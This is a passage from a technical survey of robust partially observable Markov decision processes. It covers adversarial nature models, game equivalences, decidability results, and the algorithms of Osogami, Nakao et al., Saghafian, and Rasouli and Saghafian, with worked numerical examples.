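
In Bovy and colleagues' definition, the decision maker and nature each have private observations, and both see the public ones. Nature also remembers past actions and its own earlier choices. The decision maker does not see those choices, although some algorithms assume it does, as a later section explains.

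Nature's information can matter as much as its freedom to change. Suppose only the decision maker sees the blue or red signal. Nature may still choose q as late as it likes, but it has to use the same q in both cases because it can't tell them apart. The hedge works again, and the value returns to 66⅔.

A dynamic nature gains nothing from also seeing the hidden state if the set is (s,a)-rectangular and nature already sees the decision maker's signals and actions. For a given policy, the expected future reward depends only on the record of signals and actions and on the current hidden state. Nature already assigns a separate distribution to every hidden state, so it can choose the most harmful one for each without knowing which state is the real one.

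Wind does not respond to a drone's sensor readings. A dynamic nature that responds to the decision maker's signals is therefore usually too strong a model of a physical disturbance, and analysts assume it to get a safe bound or to make computation easier.

### The equivalent game

A robust POMDP with all these details is a zero-sum partially observable stochastic game, in which two players with opposite interests control a random process and each sees only some of it. Bovy and colleagues construct the game explicitly. If the agent moves first, a round goes as follows:

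1. The game is in a state (s, f), where s is the hidden state and f lists the variables that have become permanent, with their values.
2. The decision maker picks an action a, and the game moves to (s, f, a).
3. Nature picks an assignment that agrees with f.
4. The game draws the next hidden state from the resulting distribution and adds any newly permanent values to f.

The decision maker never sees f. If nature moves first, the game instead stores nature's assignment until the decision maker has acted. Bovy and colleagues prove that the policies of the robust POMDP correspond one to one with the policies of the game, and that corresponding pairs of policies have the same value for finite horizons and for discounted rewards.

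Stickiness determines how large the game is. With zero stickiness, f is always empty, so the game has |S| + |S|·|A| states, or six for the machine with its two states and two actions. With full stickiness, nature makes only one real decision, but each of its infinitely many possible first choices leads to a different f, so the game has infinitely many states.

The game translation also helps to show that an optimal policy exists. Bovy and colleagues prove for every finite horizon that

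max over π of min over θ of R(π, θ) = min over θ of max over π of R(π, θ)

where π is the decision maker's policy, θ is nature's policy and R(π, θ) is the expected total reward. (Strictly, the theorem has suprema and infima in place of maxima and minima.) They conclude that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by deviating alone. The usual existence theorems don't apply, because nature has infinitely many assignments to choose from. The decision maker, however, has only finitely many deterministic policies over a finite horizon. The proof lets both sides randomize over complete deterministic policies and shows that the result is a convex semi-infinite game, a type for which López and Vercher had given existence conditions in 1986.

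The equality gives a way to check a solution. Any fixed policy for the decision maker gives a lower bound on the value, any fixed policy for nature gives an upper bound, and the best lower bound equals the best upper bound. In the two-signal example, the hedge and the choice p = q = 1/3 both give a bound of 66⅔, so both are optimal. Nature may also need to randomize. In the longer version of that example with full stickiness, nature's optimal policy draws one of three models at the start, with probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The decision maker's optimal policy is a best response to these probabilities, which act as a prior over models.

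Bovy and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium always exists for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, and in May 2026 Suilen still listed the game semantics of this case as an open problem. But the finite-horizon theorem does imply that the two values are equal. Discounting only makes rewards depend on the step, which a finite-horizon model can include in its state, so the theorem covers discounted rewards over any finite horizon. As in the equivalence proof for the belief MDP, rewards after the first n steps matter less as n grows, here for every pair of policies at once, so the two infinite-horizon values are also equal. This argument doesn't show that an equilibrium exists, because an equilibrium also needs policies that attain the common value.

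### Which adversary earlier methods assumed

Most early papers on robust POMDPs didn't state these assumptions, so Bovy and colleagues inferred them from the algorithms. They classified six methods, which fall into two groups:

- Osogami (2015), El Chamie and Mostafa (2018), Saghafian (2018), and Nakao, Jiang and Shen (2021) use zero stickiness and let the agent move first. The last of these is the journal version of the paper on moment-based ambiguity from the previous section.
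- Suilen and colleagues (2020) and Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), who optimize finite-state controllers, use full stickiness and let nature move first.

None of them combines full stickiness with the agent moving first, or zero stickiness with nature moving first. Bovy and colleagues think the two combinations in use are simply the most intuitive extensions of dynamic and static uncertainty.

Saghafian's paper assumes different adversaries in its problem and its algorithm. The problem has one fixed but unknown model, so nature moves first and its choice is fully sticky. The algorithm lets nature choose again at every step after seeing the action. For a pure worst-case criterion, this mismatch is safe but pessimistic, like reporting 65.5 when the true value is 66⅔. The opposite mismatch would produce a guarantee that doesn't hold.

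Comparing the reported values of two methods from different groups is therefore misleading, even on the same benchmark, because a higher value may reflect a weaker adversary rather than a better policy.

### Equivalence in both directions

Bovy and colleagues showed that every robust POMDP is a game. Two papers from 2026 also prove the converse for (s,a)-rectangular sets and a dynamic nature that sees the action before choosing. They require each set U(s, a) to be a polytope, the set of all weighted averages of finitely many corner distributions. Intervals and 1-norm balls are polytopes.

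In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) treat logical objectives such as reaching a target or avoiding a danger. They turn a robust POMDP into a game in which nature chooses only among the corners of the polytope. This gives nature finitely many actions without weakening it, because randomizing over the corners produces every other distribution in the polytope. For example, if the wear probability lies between 0.05 and 0.2, nature needs only these two values, and choosing each half of the time has the same effect as 0.125.

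Turning a game into a robust POMDP is harder because the second player in a game may receive a new observation after the first player's move and before responding. In a robust POMDP, nature responds to an action immediately, without a new observation. Latha and colleagues solve this by adding an intermediate state where the decision maker has only one available action. Nature receives the observation there, then picks from a polytope whose corners correspond to the second player's options.

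*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) extends the equivalence to rewards. Its translation preserves the whole probability distribution of the return, not just its average, up to a constant factor. For instance, because each step turns into two, a robust POMDP with discount factor 0.81 becomes a game with discount factor 0.9, and all returns are multiplied by 0.9. The equivalence therefore covers risk measures that depend only on this distribution, such as conditional value-at-risk, the average return over a given worst fraction of outcomes.

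### What an algorithm can decide

The equivalence lets researchers apply results about games to robust POMDPs. For logical objectives, these results depend on how certain the decision maker wants to be of success against every nature. "Surely" means succeeding on every possible run, which is stricter than succeeding with probability 1. "Arbitrarily close to 1" means that for any margin, however small, some policy succeeds with probability within that margin of 1.

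| Objective | Surely | With probability 1 | Arbitrarily close to 1 | At least a given probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter a bad state | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Reach a target | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete if nature sees the state, otherwise open | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Visit a target infinitely often | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete if nature sees the state, otherwise open | Undecidable | Undecidable |
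| Visit a bad state only finitely often | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

EXPTIME-complete problems are decidable, but they provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. So an algorithm can determine whether some policy keeps a drone out of a no-fly zone with probability 1 in any wind, but no algorithm can always determine whether some policy does so with probability at least 0.99. What nature knows affects only two entries in the table, and in both the problem is harder to analyze when nature knows less. Whether these two cases are decidable is a well-known open problem about games.

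For expected rewards, the hardness and undecidability results for ordinary POMDPs carry over, whatever one assumes about nature. Latha and colleagues find that robustness leaves the boundary between decidable and undecidable problems largely where it was:

- With a finite horizon, an algorithm can decide whether the value reaches a given threshold, but the exact complexity is open.
- With an infinite horizon and either total or long-run average rewards, the problem remains undecidable.
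- With discounted rewards, an algorithm can still approximate the value to any accuracy, and whether it strictly exceeds a threshold remains undecidable. Whether an algorithm can decide if the value is at least the threshold is open.

Conditional value-at-risk follows the same pattern for discounted rewards. The discounted threshold problems are open for mean-variance and entropic risk, although approximation works for them too.

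The positive results rest on Tarski's procedure for deciding statements about real numbers. With a finite horizon, the policies of both sides consist of finitely many probabilities, and the expected reward is a polynomial in them. The procedure can then decide, in principle, whether the decision maker has probabilities for which an inequality holds whatever probabilities nature chooses. For discounted rewards, one cuts off the process after enough steps and applies the same method. The argument also works for a static nature with a polytopic set, where nature's unknowns are the probabilities of one model instead of a separate choice after each history. The method is not practical, because the number of unknowns grows exponentially with the horizon.

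Robustness does make the problem computationally harder when the state is visible. An ordinary MDP can be solved in polynomial time, but Latha and colleagues prove that (s,a)-rectangular robust MDPs are at least as hard as simple stochastic games, which have no known polynomial-time algorithm. With discounted rewards, this hardness arises only when the discount factor is very close to 1, because the repeated substitution from the first section converges quickly for smaller factors.

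## Solving for the worst case over beliefs

*Robust partially observable Markov decision process* (Osogami, 2015) gave the first algorithm for robust POMDPs. Earlier methods for POMDPs with imprecise probabilities optimized for an arbitrary model in the set of possible models or for the most favorable one. Osogami kept the belief MDP and added nature's choice of model to its Bellman equation. Nature chooses after seeing the action and may choose again at every step.

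### The robust Bellman equation

Osogami merges the transition and observation kernels into one joint kernel p(s′, z | s, a), the probability of moving to s′ and observing z. For each state and action there is a convex set U(s, a) of allowed joint distributions, and nature chooses from each set independently. With n steps left, the robust value of a belief is

vₙ(b) = maxₐ minₚ { Σₛ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ_z Prₚ(z | b, a) · vₙ₋₁(τₚ(b, a, z)) }

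where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and

Prₚ(z | b, a) = Σₛ Σₛ′ b(s) p(s′, z | s, a)

τₚ(b, a, z)(s′) = Σₛ b(s) p(s′, z | s, a) / Prₚ(z | b, a)

The immediate reward doesn't depend on nature's choice of p, but the expected future value depends on it in two ways, because p determines how likely each signal is and which belief that signal leads to. In the earlier example of an alarm with uncertain accuracy, lowering the accuracy made an alarm more likely but weaker evidence that the machine was bad, so the worst case depends on both effects.

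This looks like a difficult minimization, since p also appears in a denominator. But if vₙ₋₁ is a maximum over alpha-vectors, the denominator cancels:

Prₚ(z | b, a) · vₙ₋₁(τₚ(b, a, z)) = max over α of Σₛ Σₛ′ b(s) p(s′, z | s, a) α(s′)

For a fixed α, the right side is linear in p, so its maximum over α is convex in p. Nature therefore minimizes a convex function over a convex set, a problem that standard software can solve.

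### Why the value is convex in the belief

To repeat the step, we need vₙ to be a maximum over alpha-vectors too, which is not obvious. For a fixed p, the expression in braces is convex in b, but a minimum of convex functions need not be convex.

The nervous and sluggish alarms from the section on model uncertainty show that the worst-case value function need not be convex. When P(bad) is 0.5, either alarm lets the operator name the machine's state correctly with probability 0.75. When P(bad) is 0.3 or 0.7, nature can pick the alarm that is useless at that belief, which limits the operator to a probability of 0.7. The value is therefore higher at the midpoint than at both ends, which is impossible for a convex function.

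Osogami's proof avoids the problem by having the decision maker commit to one alpha-vector α_z for each signal z before p is chosen. The expected return is then linear in p and linear in the chosen vectors, so a minimax theorem allows the order of the two choices to be reversed, provided that both are made from convex sets. U(s, a) is convex by assumption, but the set of stored vectors is not, so the decision maker must also be allowed to use weighted averages of them. Each average represents choosing at random, after the signal, which plan to continue with, using the weights as probabilities.

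Once the vectors α_z are fixed, nature's problem splits into one problem per hidden state:

α(s) = r(s, a) + γ · min over p ∈ U(s, a) of Σₛ′ Σ_z p(s′, z) α_z(s′)

This formula does not depend on the belief. The belief only weights the states, and nature's choices for different states are independent, so the worst choice for each state is the same whatever the weights are. The value vₙ(b) is the maximum of Σₛ α(s) b(s) over all actions and all choices of α_z, so it is convex in b because a maximum of linear functions is convex.

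Independence across hidden states is a restrictive assumption. With the two alarm types, it lets nature combine the sluggish alarm's behavior when the machine is bad with the nervous alarm's behavior when the machine is good. The combined alarm sounds half the time in both states, so it gives no information about the machine's state. The value at P(bad) = 0.5 drops from 0.75 to 0.5, and the value function becomes convex.

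Because each α_z can be any weighted average of stored vectors, there are infinitely many candidates for α, and Osogami notes that the value function need not be piecewise linear. It can have a curved part if the sets U(s, a) are curved, such as Euclidean balls. If the sets are polytopes, finitely many vectors are enough for any finite horizon. The best α_z then solves a linear program in which the belief appears only in the objective, so the feasible region is fixed and one of its corners is always optimal. The number of corners is finite but can be very large.

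With discounting, the values converge as the horizon grows, at the same rate as in an ordinary MDP.

### Robust point-based value iteration

Osogami's practical algorithm adapts point-based value iteration, which keeps one vector for each belief in a finite sample. For a sampled belief b, an update works as follows:

1. For each action, find nature's worst kernel p* at b by solving a convex optimization problem.
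2. For each signal z, find the stored vector α_z that is best at the belief which p* and z lead to.
3. Build the new vector α(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Σ_z p*(s′, z | s, a) α_z(s′).
4. Of the vectors for the different actions, keep the one that is best at b.

If linear inequalities describe U(s, a), the optimization in step 1 is a linear program. Osogami's main case lets each joint probability lie anywhere between 0 and 1/κ times its nominal value p̂, with κ between 0 and 1. The program is then to minimize Σ_z U_z subject to

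U_z ≥ Σₛ Σₛ′ b(s) p(s′, z | s, a) α(s′) for every signal z and stored vector α

0 ≤ p(s′, z | s, a) ≤ p̂(s′, z | s, a) / κ

Σₛ′ Σ_z p(s′, z | s, a) = 1 for every s

At the optimum, each U_z equals the largest of its lower bounds, which is the maximum over α in the Bellman equation. The machine has two states and two signals, so its program has eight unknown probabilities and two unknown U's. With κ = 0.5, a nominal wear probability of 0.1 could rise to 0.2, but an outcome that is impossible under the nominal model would remain impossible. Over a single step, the worst-case average for this set is the conditional value-at-risk under the nominal model for the worst fraction κ of outcomes. Osogami points out this equivalence between the worst-case criterion and a risk measure.

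Osogami tested the method on Heaven and Hell, a standard small POMDP. The agent knows its location but not which of two places is heaven and which is hell, and it initially considers both arrangements equally likely. It loses 1 for each step, gains 1 for reaching heaven, and loses 10 for reaching hell. A sign elsewhere on the map shows where heaven is, with a nominal error probability of 0.1 that nature can raise to 0.1/κ. The discount factor was 0.9. Osogami combined the robust update with heuristic search value iteration, which maintains upper and lower bounds on the value and looks for beliefs where the gap between them matters. This found a robust policy in 24 seconds.

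If the sign's error probability is e, an agent that follows it receives an average final reward of 1 − 11e, compared with −4.5 for a guess. Before discounting, the sign therefore adds 5.5 − 11e, which is 4.4 at the nominal error and 3.3 if nature can double the error. The agent should consult the sign only if the detour reduces its reward by less than that. As long as the error stays below 0.5, nature's worst choice is the largest error allowed, and an agent that reads the sign once and follows it does better if the true error is smaller. The experiment is therefore an easy case for the method, because in other problems nature's worst choice can leave the decision maker indifferent between actions.

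### The robust belief update and its guarantee

To use the computed values, the decision maker needs a current belief, and updating it by Bayes' rule requires a kernel. Osogami's robust belief update uses the worst-case kernel. After taking action a at belief b and observing z, the decision maker solves the optimization problem again for b and a to find the minimizing kernel p*, updates the belief to τₚ*(b, a, z), and takes the best action at this new belief.

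The updated belief is correct if nature plays p*. Otherwise, it is generally wrong, and vₙ(b) may no longer be a guarantee.

The value vₙ(b) is a guarantee for a conditional plan that the decision maker fixes in advance. The formula for α(s) takes the minimum over everything nature can do in state s, so by induction α(s) is the least that the plan can earn from s, even against an adversary that knows the hidden state. The plan that attains the maximum at b therefore earns at least vₙ(b) on average, though it may have to randomize after some signals.

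A policy that chooses a new action at each updated belief doesn't always have this guarantee. Nature's minimum often lies at a kink of the value function, where two continuations are equally good against p* but can differ greatly in value against another kernel.

The two-signal example of Bovy and colleagues from the previous section shows how much can be lost. With a nature that chooses after the signal, the guaranteed value was 65.5. After a blue signal, nature's worst choice is p = 83/270 and q = 0.1, which makes actions a and b both worth 64.33. After a red signal it is q = 1/3, and both actions are worth 66.67. The robust belief update therefore leads to a tie after either signal. Suppose the decision maker breaks each tie by picking one action, and nature then picks the most harmful probabilities for it:

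| Action | Guaranteed after blue | Guaranteed after red |
|---|---|---|
| a | 19 | 10 |
| b | 11 | 20 |
| a or b by a fair coin | 55 | 55 |
| a or b with the plan's weights | 64.33 | 66.67 |

The plan chooses a with probability 1/3 after blue and 2/3 after red, which guarantees an average of 65.5. Flipping a fair coin guarantees 55, and the best way of picking one fixed action for each signal guarantees only 19.5. A decision maker who looks only at the updated belief has no reason to choose the plan's probabilities.

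Ties can also invalidate the point-based algorithm's lower bound. Osogami's version uses a single best vector for each signal and has no rule for ties. If it picks action a's vector at the blue belief, step 3 produces a vector with entries 61.5 for state X and 90 for state Y. This vector is right at the blue belief, but it gives certainty of Y a value of 90, when the true value is 66.67, so the stored vectors are no longer a lower bound. The remedy is to use the weighted average of the tied vectors required by the minimax theorem, and to take the minimum for each state again. The linear program already provides the weights, as the multipliers of the constraints on U_z. In the example, this gives a vector with entries 66.67 and 43.33, which is a valid lower bound at every belief.

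The re-optimized policy is safe when there are no ties. If each signal has positive probability under p* and leads to a belief where only one vector is best, then nature's objective has no kink at p*. This makes p* nature's best reply to those vectors as well, so no other kernel can push the return below vₙ(b). The same condition must hold at every later belief. If a signal is impossible under p*, the robust update divides zero by zero, even though nature may still be able to produce that signal with another kernel.

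A decision maker can avoid both problems by keeping track of the plan instead of the belief. To do this, they store each vector with its action and, for each possible signal, a set of weights over the next vectors. After a signal, they draw the next vector using the weights for that signal and take that vector's action. They use the belief only once, to choose the first vector.

### When the realized probabilities are revealed

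Nakao, Jiang and Shen remove the difficulty by assuming that the decision maker learns the kernel after each step. In *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity*, nature chooses a distribution μ over kernels from an ambiguity set D, and chance then draws the kernel p for this step from μ. At the end of the step, the decision maker sees both the signal and p. The Bellman equation becomes

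vₙ(b) = maxₐ min over μ ∈ D(a) of E over p ~ μ of { Σₛ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ_z Prₚ(z | b, a) · vₙ₋₁(τₚ(b, a, z)) }

Since p is known by the time of the update, τₚ gives the true probabilities of the hidden states, and a single belief again summarizes the whole history. Ties do not matter, because the decision maker knows the belief that results from nature's choice before picking the next action. A deterministic policy is therefore optimal.

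The assumption suits systems that are well understood once outside conditions are known. The main example is influenza. Officials have to choose control measures before they know how fast the disease will spread that week, but they may be able to work out the probabilities afterwards from humidity, travel and the evolution of the virus. Another example is a power grid that engineers can simulate reliably once they know the wind and sunshine.

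Nakao and colleagues read Osogami as making the same assumption, although Osogami's paper doesn't state it. The assumption doesn't affect the value when the sets are convex and independent across states. A decision maker who sees the kernels can do no worse than one who doesn't, and the fixed plan described above guarantees vₙ(b) without that information. The assumption does affect which policy achieves the value. Re-optimizing at each belief is safe if the kernels are revealed, but otherwise the decision maker may need the plan's randomization.

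The paper's main ambiguity set contains all distributions under which each joint probability deviates from its mean estimate p̄ by at most c on average. The expression in braces is convex in p, so spreading μ around its mean can only raise the expected value. Nature therefore does best by putting all probability on one kernel, as the authors note. That kernel must lie within c of p̄ in every entry, so for this set the distributional problem has the same values as Osogami's with intervals of half-width c. A more general version of the set also restricts which kernels can occur and allows uncertain rewards.

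In the main experiment, a two-state influenza model, an epidemic is either under way or not. The decision maker sees a weekly rate of flu-like illness and chooses among three levels of control and an inspection, with a discount factor of 0.95. The authors drew ten random values for the transition probability under the strictest control during an epidemic. The ordinary POMDP used their mean, the distributional model their mean absolute deviation, and the robust model the largest deviation. They then ran each policy 5,000 times against each model's version of nature. The table gives the median total reward, with the 5th percentile in brackets:

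| Policy | Nominal probabilities | Distributional adversary | Robust adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary POMDP | −541 (−657) | −610 (−696) | −597 (−711) |
| Distributionally robust | −559 (−669) | −590 (−678) | −594 (−706) |
| Robust | −570 (−689) | −586 (−692) | −598 (−699) |

Against each nature, the policy designed for it has the best 5th percentile reward. The medians don't always follow this pattern. The robust policy has the best median against the distributional adversary, and the three medians against the robust adversary lie within 4 of each other, with standard errors of 1 to 2. Full robustness lowers the median reward by about 5% if the nominal probabilities are right, and raises the 5th percentile against the harshest adversary by 12. Each adversary plays the choices computed in its own model, which may not be the most harmful ones for the policy being tested, so the table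 doesn't give any policy's true worst case.

When the probabilities under the mildest control level were more ambiguous, the optimal policy switched to inspection at a lower believed probability of an epidemic. The paper also tested the assumption that the decision maker learns the exact probabilities, by adding noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.3. The mean, spread and extreme percentiles of the reward all stayed within 2.5% of their values without noise. The paper concludes that this is a weak assumption, but the noise affected only one transition probability under one action.

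Solving also took longer with more ambiguity. In a larger model with eight states, the solver needed 614 seconds when one of four actions had ambiguous probabilities and 1,497 seconds when all four did. The optimal value fell from −62.6 to −73.0. The usual proof that heuristic search terminates doesn't apply because nature can choose from a continuum of distributions, so the evidence for convergence is numerical.

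### Weighing the worst case against the best

A pure worst-case criterion can be too cautious. Saghafian (2015), in *Ambiguous Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, the manuscript of the 2018 paper mentioned in the previous section, also gives weight to the best case. The decision maker has a finite list M of models, each a complete pair of kernels. For a model m, let

h(b, a, m) = Σ_z Pr_m(z | b, a) · vₙ₋₁(τ_m(b, a, z))

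be the expected future value under m. The Bellman equation is

vₙ(b) = maxₐ { Σₛ b(s) r(s, a) + γ [ ρ · min over m of h(b, a, m) + (1 − ρ) · max over m of h(b, a, m) ] }

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of pessimism. (The literature writes α for it and calls these preferences α-maximin.) Setting ρ = 1 gives the worst-case criterion, and setting ρ = 0 gives the best-case criterion. Saghafian motivates intermediate values with experiments on how people choose investments and surveys in which entrepreneurs show little aversion to ambiguity.

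To keep a single belief, the equation assumes that the worst and best models are chosen in every period regardless of earlier choices. The value it assigns to each model's next belief also assumes that the decision maker will know to update with that model. If the worst and best models differ, there are two candidates for the next belief, and the equation alone doesn't determine which to carry forward.

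Since each model on the list covers all hidden states at once, Osogami's independence assumption fails and the value need not be convex. Saghafian gives an example with three states, three signals, three actions and three models, at ρ = 0.95 and γ = 0.9 over three periods. The value is convex if the ambiguity set has a "dominant worst-case member", a model that is the worst at every belief for a given action and period. The minimum over models is then an expected value under one known model, which is convex. The best-case term needs no condition, because a maximum of convex functions is always convex. If such a member exists and ρ = 1, the problem reduces to an ordinary POMDP, and the decision maker needs only the ordinary belief computed with the dominant model to obtain the optimal value.

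The machine with an uncertain wear probability has this property, because more wear is worse whatever the operator believes. So does the alarm with an accuracy between 0.7 and 0.9, because its signals at 0.7 are a scrambled version of those at 0.9. Saghafian generalizes the alarm case, claiming that a model is dominant if its signals are a scrambled version of every other model's signals. The manuscript's definition of scrambling compares only how signals depend on the previous hidden state, which is too weak if the models' transition probabilities differ. For example, if two models have the same completely useless alarm, each counts as a scrambled version of the other, even if the machine never wears out in one and often does in the other. The claim is sound if all models share the same transition probabilities and one model's observation kernel is a scrambled version of every other model's.

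In the three-model example, a fully pessimistic decision maker chooses the first action at more beliefs than any other decision maker, and a fully optimistic one favors the third. Saghafian also compares policies by their largest loss relative to someone who knows the true model. In a representative numerical example, an intermediate ρ does better by this measure than either extreme. This doesn't contradict the case for ρ = 1, which uses a different measure. Unlike the value for ρ = 1, the value for an intermediate ρ is not a guarantee. Suppose the operator starts from P(bad) = 0.5 and earns 1 for correctly naming the machine's state after one signal. If the alarm's accuracy may be either 0.7 or 0.9, the value with ρ = 0.5 is 0.8, but the operator would earn only 0.7 on average with the less accurate alarm.

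### What later work kept and what it replaced

Researchers still use point-based methods. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) develops exact and point-based algorithms for a finite list of models by rewriting the problem as a POMDP with a set of possible initial beliefs. Later work has kept the robust belief update less often. *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Rasouli and Saghafian, 2018) drops the assumption that the decision maker learns the realized kernel, and replaces the single belief with a set of beliefs. Other researchers optimize finite-state controllers, which need no belief when they run.

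Later work has also changed how researchers test a robust policy. Computing vₙ(b) doesn't show what a policy earns in its own worst case, as the ties in the two-signal example demonstrate. In *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs*, Krale, Bovy and colleagues (2025) solve an equivalent MDP to search for the nature policy that most reduces a given policy's value. They also adapt two upper bounds from ordinary POMDPs to estimate how far a policy is from the optimum, and construct three benchmarks that a solver can't handle by assuming a naive adversary.

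## When the decision maker never learns which model was used

Osogami's robust update assumes that nature played the worst kernel, and Nakao and colleagues assume that the decision maker eventually sees the kernel. Rasouli and Saghafian make neither assumption. Each sequence of kernels that nature might have used produces a different belief from the same actions and signals, so a single history leads to a set of beliefs. The decision maker can carry this set forward, but needs more than the set to choose well.

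### Updating a set of beliefs

Let B be the set of beliefs that the history allows. After action a and signal z, the new set is

B′ = { τ(b, a, z) computed with (P, O) : b ∈ B, (P, O) ∈ U, and z has positive probability }

The decision maker updates every belief in the set with every model. Suppose the machine's operator starts at P(bad) = 0.3, the alarm is right with probability 0.8, and the daily chance of wear is between 0.05 and 0.2. After a day of running and an alarm, P(bad) is between 0.668 and 0.759. If the alarm stays silent on the second day, the range becomes 0.352 to 0.511. After a repair, the set contains only the belief P(bad) = 0.

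A model drops out of the set only if it gives the observed signal probability zero. A model that made the signal very unlikely stays in and counts as much as the others, so the set can be slow to shrink. Suppose the operator starts with every belief P(bad) from 0 to 1 and only runs the machine. A bad machine stays bad and can always produce silence, so the belief P(bad) = 1 is still in the set after a month of silent days. Lim and Park (2026) describe the general effect in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*. If every state gives the data positive probability, updating all possible priors returns all possible priors, so the decision maker learns nothing from the data.

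Rasouli and Saghafian prove that the set of beliefs is a sufficient statistic, so it determines the possible distributions of everything still to come. The theorem requires that nature's future options depend only on the current state, not on nature's earlier choices.

They show why with a physician who can see that a patient is sick and has one decision left. An untreated patient stays sick with probability α. Not treating is worth −15 if α = 0.5 and −19 if α = 0.9, while treating is worth −16 in both cases. If α is the same in every period, a physician who knows that it was 0.5 last time should not treat, but one who doesn't know should treat. When α is linked across periods like this, the decision maker has to store each belief together with the model that produced it. If nature can choose α afresh each time, its earlier value doesn't matter.

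### The physician's second decision

In an ordinary POMDP, the belief is enough both for predicting and for choosing actions. Rasouli and Saghafian use a second version of the example to show that a set of beliefs is enough for predicting but not for choosing actions.

The physician now can't see the patient's health and has no probability for it. The patient was either healthy or sick at the start, and the physician has already treated once, which cost 50 if the patient was healthy and 20 if sick. A healthy patient stayed healthy, and a sick one recovered with probability 0.5. The test that followed was uninformative. So there are two possible beliefs, that the patient is certainly healthy or that the patient is sick with probability 0.5.

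The physician must decide whether to treat again. Treating costs 4.5 for a healthy patient and 16 for a sick one, and always leaves the patient healthy. Not treating costs nothing for a healthy patient and 10 for a sick one, and the patient's condition then persists with probability α, which nature sets to 0.5 or 0.9. A patient who is sick at the end costs another 10. The expected future rewards are

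| Patient at the start | Not treating, α = 0.9 | Not treating, α = 0.5 | Treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −1 | −5 | −4.5 |
| Sick | −10 | −10 | −10.25 |

The worst case is −10 without treatment and −10.25 with it, so a physician who looks only at the future does not treat. But the aim was to maximize the worst-case total, and the first treatment cost different amounts in the two cases:

| Patient at the start | Already collected | Worst total, not treating | Total, treating |
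|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −50 | −55 | −54.5 |
| Sick | −20 | −30 | −30.25 |

Now treating is better, with a worst case of −54.5 against −55.

The past cost can't be changed, but it determines which patient is the worst case. When only future costs count, the worst case is a patient who started sick, for whom not treating is slightly better. When past costs are included, it is a patient who started healthy, for whom treating is slightly better. A physician who assigned a single probability w to the patient having started healthy could ignore past costs, because they would add the same amount to both options. With α = 0.5, this physician would treat if 0.5w > 0.25(1 − w), or w > 1/3. The two worst-case calculations give the same advice as setting w = 0 and w = 1, respectively.

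The example takes the first treatment as given. A physician planning for the worst case from the start would not have chosen it, because skipping the first treatment and giving the second costs at most 14 + 16 = 30.

### Adding the reward-to-reach

Rasouli and Saghafian's remedy is to attach to each possible belief b its reward-to-reach c, the expected reward already collected if nature's past choices were the ones that lead to b. The state of the new decision process is then a set of pairs:

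Θ = { (b, c) : some sequence of nature's past choices gives belief b and expected past reward c }

If several sequences give the same belief, only the lowest c matters, because the future looks the same in each case and nature would pick the one with the worst past. Their theorem says that this set is an information state, under the same rectangularity condition as before. After t steps, the decision maker chooses a distribution over actions to maximize

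min over (b, c) ∈ Θ and nature's next choice of { c + γᵗ E[ r + γ V(Θ′) ] }

where Θ′ is the set after the next signal and V(Θ′) is the expected future reward if the decision maker keeps using this rule. The factor γᵗ discounts the future to the same date as the past.

In the physician's case, Θ consists of two pairs. If we also allow every probability that the patient started healthy, Θ becomes a line segment. For each probability p between 0 and 0.5 that the patient is now sick, the reward-to-reach is −50 + 60p. A linear function on a segment has its minimum at one of the ends, so the decision doesn't change.

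If the decision maker learns each kernel, there is only one pair. Its c adds the same amount to every policy, so c cancels when policies are compared, and the ordinary belief is enough.

However, one expected past reward per belief is not always enough to compute the next set. Suppose the physician gives both starting conditions probability 0.5. After the first treatment, the patient is sick with probability 0.25 and the expected past reward is −35. A positive result from a test with accuracy 0.8 then lowers the probability of a healthy start to 0.286 and raises the expected past reward to −28.6. If the first treatment had given a reward of −35 under both starting conditions, the belief and expected past reward before the test would have been the same, but the expected past reward would have stayed at −35 after it. A correct update requires the expected past reward for each current hidden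 state. Rasouli and Saghafian's recursion computes the next set from the current pairs alone, so it needs this extension whenever a signal is informative about past rewards.

The larger state is hard to compute with even without the extension. If nature has k possible kernels at each step, there can be kᵗ pairs after t steps. With two possible wear probabilities, that is 1,024 pairs after ten days and over a million after twenty. A value function must assign a number to every possible set of pairs, so neither a grid of beliefs nor a list of alpha-vectors can represent it directly. Rasouli and Saghafian call the recursion relatively efficient because the state doesn't have to include the growing history, but they leave approximation methods to future work.

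### Fewer policies and fewer models

Two further results are meant to shrink the search. The first is that some deterministic policy is optimal if nature observes the decision maker's actions. As in the earlier one-decision example, a coin toss gives no protection if nature sees the result.

This result needs another condition, because nature may have to move before a later action. Suppose nature secretly makes the machine good or bad, and the operator then earns 1 for naming its state correctly. Even though nature has seen every earlier action, any fixed answer earns 0 in the worst case, while a coin toss earns 0.5 on average. The two-signal example of Bovy and colleagues has the same structure. Deterministic policies are enough if the decision maker also learns what nature chose, as Nakao and colleagues assume.

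The second result applies when the decision maker's signals do not directly depend on which distribution nature selected. Two ambiguity sets with the same convex hull then give the same optimal policy and value, so one can replace a set by the vertices of its hull. Rasouli and Saghafian illustrate this with the urn of 30 red and 60 blue or green balls, adding the condition that the numbers of blue and green balls differ by at least 20. The probability of blue is then at most 2/9 or at least 4/9. The hull fills the gap between these ranges, but its only vertices are "no blue" and "no green", so these two distributions can replace the whole set. Rasouli and Saghafian also prove that the vertices of a rectangular set form a rectangular set, so the recursion still applies.

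We already used this reduction for a wear probability that nature can change daily. It does not work for a constant wear probability, because the theorem is about distributions over whole runs. An equal mixture of machines that always wear at 0.05 and machines that always wear at 0.2 doesn't behave like a machine that always wears at 0.125. The chance of surviving two days is 0.771 for the mixture and 0.766 for the single machine.

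### When the best plan stops looking best

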